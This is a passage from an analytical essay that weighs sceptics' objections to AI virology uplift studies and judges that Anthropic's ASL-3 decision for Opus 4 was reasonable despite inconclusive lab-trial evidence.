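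Sceptics answer that written tests miss the hardest parts of the work. Ho and Berg describe two of their objections. One is that laboratory work depends on physical skill learned by practice, often through repeated failure. The other is that making a virus takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Norwood (2025), whom they quote, accepts that AI may help with design but argues that designs still need repeated real-world testing.

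Hong and colleagues' result fits this view well. Models of the same generation raised novices' scores on virology questions fivefold but produced no detectable gain in laboratory work. The participants also had a laboratory to work in, which an amateur would first have to find. Sceptics can also discount the written results because they come from ten people answering questions with prepared answers, which a person working in a laboratory doesn't have.

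Ho and Berg think these objections have some merit but may be overstated. Expert virologists do not seem to consider a lack of hands-on skill a much greater obstacle than others, and many people already have access to suitable laboratories. Anthropic reports a similar disagreement among the experts it surveyed and says it is unsure how uplift in its own trials translates to the real world.

The sceptics have the better case about what the scores prove. A high score on the virology test does not show that an amateur could do the work, and the only randomised laboratory trial found no benefit. But this does not make the Opus 4 decision a mistake. Anthropic's rule required evidence that the risk was low, and an inconclusive trial would not have provided it. The sceptics' argument would have more weight against a more restrictive measure, such as withholding a model altogether, which only a much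 higher probability of danger would justify.

The studies provide less evidence about whether the safeguards work. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards. Only 11% of participants used Opus 4, though, so the finding mostly concerns models without ASL-3 protections.

A larger laboratory trial with current models would help settle the dispute, particularly if it recorded how far each person got, but Ho and Berg expect some uncertainty to remain. A trial could overstate the danger by using an easy substitute task or supplying equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain. It could also understate the danger, because a determined group might keep trying much longer than any volunteer.
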